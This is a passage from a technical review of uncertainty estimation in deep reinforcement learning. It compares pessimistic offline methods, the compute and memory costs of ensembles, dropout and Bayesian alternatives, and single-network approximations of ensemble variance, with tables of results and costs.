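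where $\bar q_\pi$ and $\sigma_\pi$ are the mean and standard deviation, across the critics, of the policy's average value. This is a lower confidence bound on the policy as a whole, so errors that cancel out do not count. The radius $\Upsilon$ is chosen so that the ellipsoid covers, for example, 90% of the critics' vectors. If the policy always takes the same action in a state, the box and the convex hull give the same result, so a DQN that always takes its highest-valued action would gain less from the change of shape.

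The method estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among an ensemble of critics, though one version replaces the ensemble with an epinet. Because each critic learns from the same pessimistic target, the method needs random priors, early stopping or another way to preserve their disagreement.

The experiments used records of 1,000 to 100,000 steps from cautious, neutral and risk-seeking policies. In the averages below, 100 is the return of a reference policy trained with direct access to the task.

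| Task and number of steps | Box (SAC-N) | Convex hull | Ellipsoid | Epinet ellipsoid | Policy that made the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, 1,000 | 76 | 74 | 79 | 77 | 90 |
| CartPole, 10,000 | 96 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 | 69 | 74 | 97 | 97 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 10,000 | 93 | 99 | 101 | 102 | 89 |
| LunarLander, 100,000 | 98 | 100 | 104 | 106 | 89 |

The ellipsoids helped most on LunarLander with little data, where SAC-N scored 69, well below the policy that collected the data. On CartPole with 1,000 steps, every method scored lower than that policy, so copying it perfectly would have worked better.

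All these tests took place in the environment that produced the training data. The method guards against actions missing from the data, not changes in what the agent observes. During training, it lowers the estimated value of unrecorded actions in recorded states, so the policy learns to avoid them. Once deployed, the policy acts without the critics. If a sensor fails and the policy receives an input unlike any in the data, nothing in its training has made its response cautious.

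Pessimism can still reduce the shift caused by an agent's own behaviour, because the agent is less likely to reach unfamiliar states if it keeps to actions well covered by its training data. But pessimism cannot prevent changes in the environment itself, such as a floor becoming slippery.

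## What the methods cost

Thompson sampling needs one sampled value function per decision, whereas estimating a standard deviation for a bonus, a penalty or a fallback trigger takes several samples for every state the agent encounters. The same posterior can therefore require little compute for Thompson sampling but a lot for deciding when to switch to a fallback controller. Ensembles also take more compute to train, because every member has to be trained even if only one chooses the action.

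### Counting the work in an Atari network

Osband and colleagues built Bootstrapped DQN (2016) from the standard Atari network, which has three convolutional layers, a dense layer of 512 units and an output for each action. The counts below are for 18 actions.

| Layer | Parameters | Multiplications per pass |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8,224 | 3.28 million |
| Second convolution | 32,832 | 2.65 million |
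| Third convolution | 36,928 | 1.81 million |
| Dense layer | 1,606,144 | 1.61 million |
| Output layer | 9,234 | 0.01 million |
| Total | 1.69 million | 9.35 million |

The convolutions hold less than 5% of the parameters but do 83% of the multiplications, because they apply the same small filters across the screen. The first layer uses each of its weights at 400 positions, whereas the dense layers use each weight once.

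When ten heads share the same convolutional layers, only the dense layers are repeated. This design needs about 16.2 million parameters, 9.6 times as many as a single network, but only 23.9 million multiplications, or 2.6 times as many. Ten separate networks need ten times as many of both as a single network.

Dropout adds no parameters. If it applies only to the dense layers, the convolutional features are the same under every mask, so the agent can compute them once. Ten passes then take 2.6 times as much computation as one. If dropout applies to every layer, they take ten times as much.

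The table extends the count to the other methods, with a plain DQN as 1. It excludes target networks and the optimiser's memory. The last column shows the computation needed to get a variance for every action, using ten samples for methods that require sampling. Drawing a single value function for Thompson sampling takes about one pass for every method in the table, plus the computation to draw new weights where the method requires them.

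| Method | Stored numbers | Training work per batch | Computing a variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, dense layers only | 1 | About 1 | 2.6 |
| Dropout, every layer | 1 | About 1 | 10 |
| Ten separate networks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten heads, shared convolutions | 9.6 | About 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Last-layer inference (BDQN) | 3.8 | About 1, plus periodic refits | 1.5 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 2 | About 1, plus a random draw per weight | 10 |
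| Epistemic Value Estimation | 2 | One extra gradient pass | 10 |
| Langevin sampling, ten saved copies | 10 | About 1, but often more updates | 10 |
| Deep kernel learning | 1.1 | About 1 | 1.02 |

BDQN stores a 512 by 512 covariance matrix for each action, 4.7 million numbers in all. It refits on 100,000 transitions every 100,000 steps, which averages one or two extra passes per step. A full covariance matrix over all the network's weights would have about 2.9 trillion entries, so Epistemic Value Estimation keeps only the diagonal. The figures for deep kernel learning assume 64 features and 80 inducing points per action, the sizes Charpentier and colleagues used on much smaller tasks. Their evidential DQN also needs only one pass, and the amount of computation depends on the size of its normalizing flow.

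Ten samples give only a rough estimate of the variance. If the samples are Gaussian, the typical relative error of a variance estimate from $K$ samples is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 47% for ten samples and 16% for 80. A dropout agent can reduce this error by making extra passes when a decision matters, but an ensemble needs extra members trained in advance.

Decision time is seldom the main obstacle at this scale. A processor that does ten billion multiplications a second would need about 1 millisecond for the plain network, 2.4 for ten heads and 9 for ten separate networks, whereas Hoel and colleagues' simulated truck chose an action once a second. The weights also need little memory. At four bytes each, 16.2 million parameters take up 65 megabytes, compared with about 7 gigabytes for a replay buffer of a million Atari frames. A naive ensemble that gave each of its ten members a separate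 buffer would need 70 gigabytes, so the heads of Bootstrapped DQN share one.

### Measured times

Bootstrapped DQN with ten heads took less than 20% longer to run than DQN on the same hardware, although its network does 2.6 times as many multiplications. The hardware can process the heads in parallel, and part of the run time is probably spent running the game and moving data, which takes equally long for both agents.

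Osband and colleagues achieved part of this saving by giving up the bootstrap and training every head on all the data. If each head learns from only half the transitions, it can't use half of every shared batch, and they note that training then needs about twice as many updates.

The heads add much more computing time in EDE, the quantile ensemble tested on Procgen. Jiang and colleagues timed it on a Tesla V100 graphics processor. Each algorithm step covers 64 steps of play, so 25 million steps of play take about 391,000 algorithm steps. The last column is the time per algorithm step multiplied by 391,000.

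| Agent | Seconds per algorithm step | Hours per training run |
|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN | 0.136 | 15 |
| EDE, three heads | 0.233 | 25 |
| EDE, five heads | 0.341 | 37 |

Each additional EDE head adds about 0.05 seconds, more than a third of the time QR-DQN takes. EDE draws a separate batch of 512 transitions for each head, so the shared image layers process five batches per update instead of one. The heads are also large. With 200 quantiles for each of 15 actions, one head has about 2.6 million weights, more than the entire Atari DQN. Three heads performed about as well as five, so most users could use three and save 12 hours per run.

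The two papers used different networks and hardware, but the contrast suggests that the number of batches matters more than the number of heads. Sharing layers can weaken detection, because feature collapse in those layers affects every head at once and keeps their disagreement from rising.

Schmitt and colleagues report no running times for Epistemic Value Estimation. They describe the overhead as one additional gradient pass and count one-twentieth as many parameters as in an ensemble of 20 networks with random priors. This count includes everything an agent must store. Each ensemble member has its weights, a prior network, a target network and two running averages for the optimiser, so 20 members store 100 sets of numbers. The Epistemic Value Estimation agent stores five, with the squared gradients in place of the prior. To keep the implementation simple, it draws the weights once for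 a whole batch of TD targets, although a separate draw for each transition would be more accurate. Schmitt and colleagues partly made up for this by replacing one batch of 128 transitions with ten batches of 12.

DP-DQN, which trains on invented transitions as well as real ones, must refit its network before every episode to get a new sample. An exact sample would require training on the whole replay buffer each time, so Vashishtha approximates it by taking one gradient step for every two moves in the episode, the usual update rate. The invented transitions enlarge each batch from $B$ to $B+50$. Average resource use on a 20 by 20 Deep Sea grid, with one processor core, was as follows.

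| Agent | Milliseconds per move | Total processor time to solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.38 | Never solved it |
| DP-DQN | 0.43 | 5.2 s |
| Ensemble of 20 with random priors | 1.05 | 103.3 s |

DP-DQN was 20 times faster overall, but faster moves accounted for only a factor of 2.4. The rest came from needing fewer episodes, an advantage that depended on its optimistic invented rewards. The ensemble's relative slowdown per move would probably be greater with larger networks. Each network here has a single hidden layer of 20 units, so fixed overheads likely take up much of the time, and running 20 networks takes less than three times as long as running one.

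DP-DQN saves compute when used for exploration, but estimating a variance would require several refitted networks, which would remove the saving. In the ring-shaped regression test, Vashishtha measured how long each method took to produce ten sampled models: 5.9 seconds for the Dirichlet process method, 5.4 for an ensemble with random priors, 6.9 for a plain ensemble, 2.1 for Bayes by Backprop and 0.7 for dropout. Random priors add work, yet the plain ensemble took longer, which suggests that differences of about a second mean little. Dropout and Bayes by Backprop were clearly faster because each trains only one network, but they were worse than the ensembles at separating the empty centre from the ring.

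### Predicting an ensemble's variance with one network

According to Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, methods with a sound theoretical basis tend to require a lot of computation, while the estimates from methods that require little remain poorly understood. One response is to make a small ensemble more diverse. Zanger gives its members different ways of representing the distribution of returns, and these small ensembles explored better than larger ones whose members were all alike. Another response is to train one network to predict how much an ensemble's members would disagree, without training the ensemble.

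Zanger, Van der Vaart and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Similarity Distillation*, do this using the theory of very wide networks. The neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$ is the inner product of the network's gradients at two inputs. It measures how much a training step on one input changes the prediction at the other. For infinitely wide networks the kernel stays fixed during training, and with suitable random starting functions the variance of an infinite ensemble at $x$ is

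$$\Theta(x,x) - k_x^\top K^{-1} k_x$$

where $k_x$ lists the similarities $\Theta(x_i,x)$ between $x$ and each training input $x_i$, and the matrix $K$ holds the similarities between the training inputs themselves. With a million transitions, the matrix to invert would have a trillion entries. However, the second term is also what a single wide network would predict at $x$ if its training labels were the similarities $\Theta(x_i,x)$. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore replace the matrix inversion.

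Suppose there is one training input, with similarity 1 to itself and 0.6 to $x$. A network trained to output 0.6 at the training input predicts $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ at $x$. If $\Theta(x,x)$ is 1, the ensemble variance at $x$ is $1 - 0.36 = 0.64$. At the training input, the label and the prediction are both 1, so the variance is zero.

These labels depend on $x$, so each new state would need its own network. To avoid this, the method gives the network a second input $c$ and trains it to predict $\Theta(x_i,c)$ for many pairs. To get the variance at $x$, it sets both inputs to $x$ and subtracts the prediction from $\Theta(x,x)$. This last step makes the method approximate, because the network must generalise to unseen values of $c$. In practice, the method also uses only the last layer's gradients to compute the similarities.

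Zanger and colleagues tested shift detection on image classifiers rather than Q-networks. They trained each model on one of four datasets of digits, characters or clothing, then measured how well its uncertainty distinguished that dataset's images from the other three datasets and from corrupted copies. The AUROC figures are averages over the four datasets and ten seeds. Random network distillation, one of the comparison methods, trains a network to match the outputs of a fixed random network and uses the error as a sign of novelty.

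| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.857 |
| Ensemble of 3 | 0.923 |
| Ensemble of 15 | 0.940 |
| Random network distillation | 0.944 |
| Similarity distillation, training images only | 0.966 |
| Similarity distillation, plus altered training images | 0.982 |
| Similarity distillation, plus unlabelled images from the shifted data | 0.986 |

The single network that imitates an ensemble may have beaten the real one because 15 networks give a noisy estimate of the variance, while the single network is meant to estimate the variance of infinitely many. Its best score requires unlabelled examples of the shift to be detected, which an engineer may not have. Telling digits from clothing is also much easier than detecting that a floor has become slippery.

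A single network predicts less accurately than an ensemble. The ensemble of 15 networks classified 97.2% of familiar images correctly, compared with 96.3% for the single network trained with similarity distillation. The difference could matter more for control. In the truck experiments, an ensemble of DQNs had far fewer collisions than a single DQN, even without a rule that used its uncertainty.

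Zanger and colleagues also used the predicted variance as an exploration bonus for Rainbow in VizDoom, a first-person maze with a reward only at the goal. Their agent was the only one to find the goal with all ten seeds in all three versions of the maze, ahead of a bootstrapped ensemble with random priors. They added the bonus to the reward, so TD learning passed it back to earlier states. The variance formula assumes ordinary regression with fixed data and does not include uncertainty about later states.

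*Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) builds that uncertainty into the estimate. It starts with a fixed random network $g$ and invents rewards for which $g$ is exactly the right value function:

$$r_g = g(s,a) - \gamma\, g(s',a')$$

Here $a'$ is the next action of the policy under study. A second network $u$ learns from these rewards by TD learning, and the uncertainty is the squared error $(u-g)^2$. If the data cover everything that can follow from a state, $u$ can recover $g$ and the error goes to zero. If a familiar state leads to an unexplored corridor, $u$ is wrong in the corridor, and its TD targets carry that error back to the familiar state. Both networks can take a description of the policy as an input, so one pair can be used for many policies.

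The invented reward is the negative of the reward that a random prior function adds to the TD target. The method therefore isolates the part of a randomized prior that training has not cancelled, much as DEVOTE does. Like DEVOTE's corrector, it does not account for noise in the real rewards.

The method needs two networks, however many ensemble members they replace. But a single squared error is one random draw, with a standard deviation 1.4 times its mean if the errors are Gaussian. Averaging over ten independent outputs would reduce that ratio to 0.45, about the same as for the variance of a ten-member ensemble. If those outputs shared their convolutional layers, they would mainly increase memory use, as ten bootstrap heads do.
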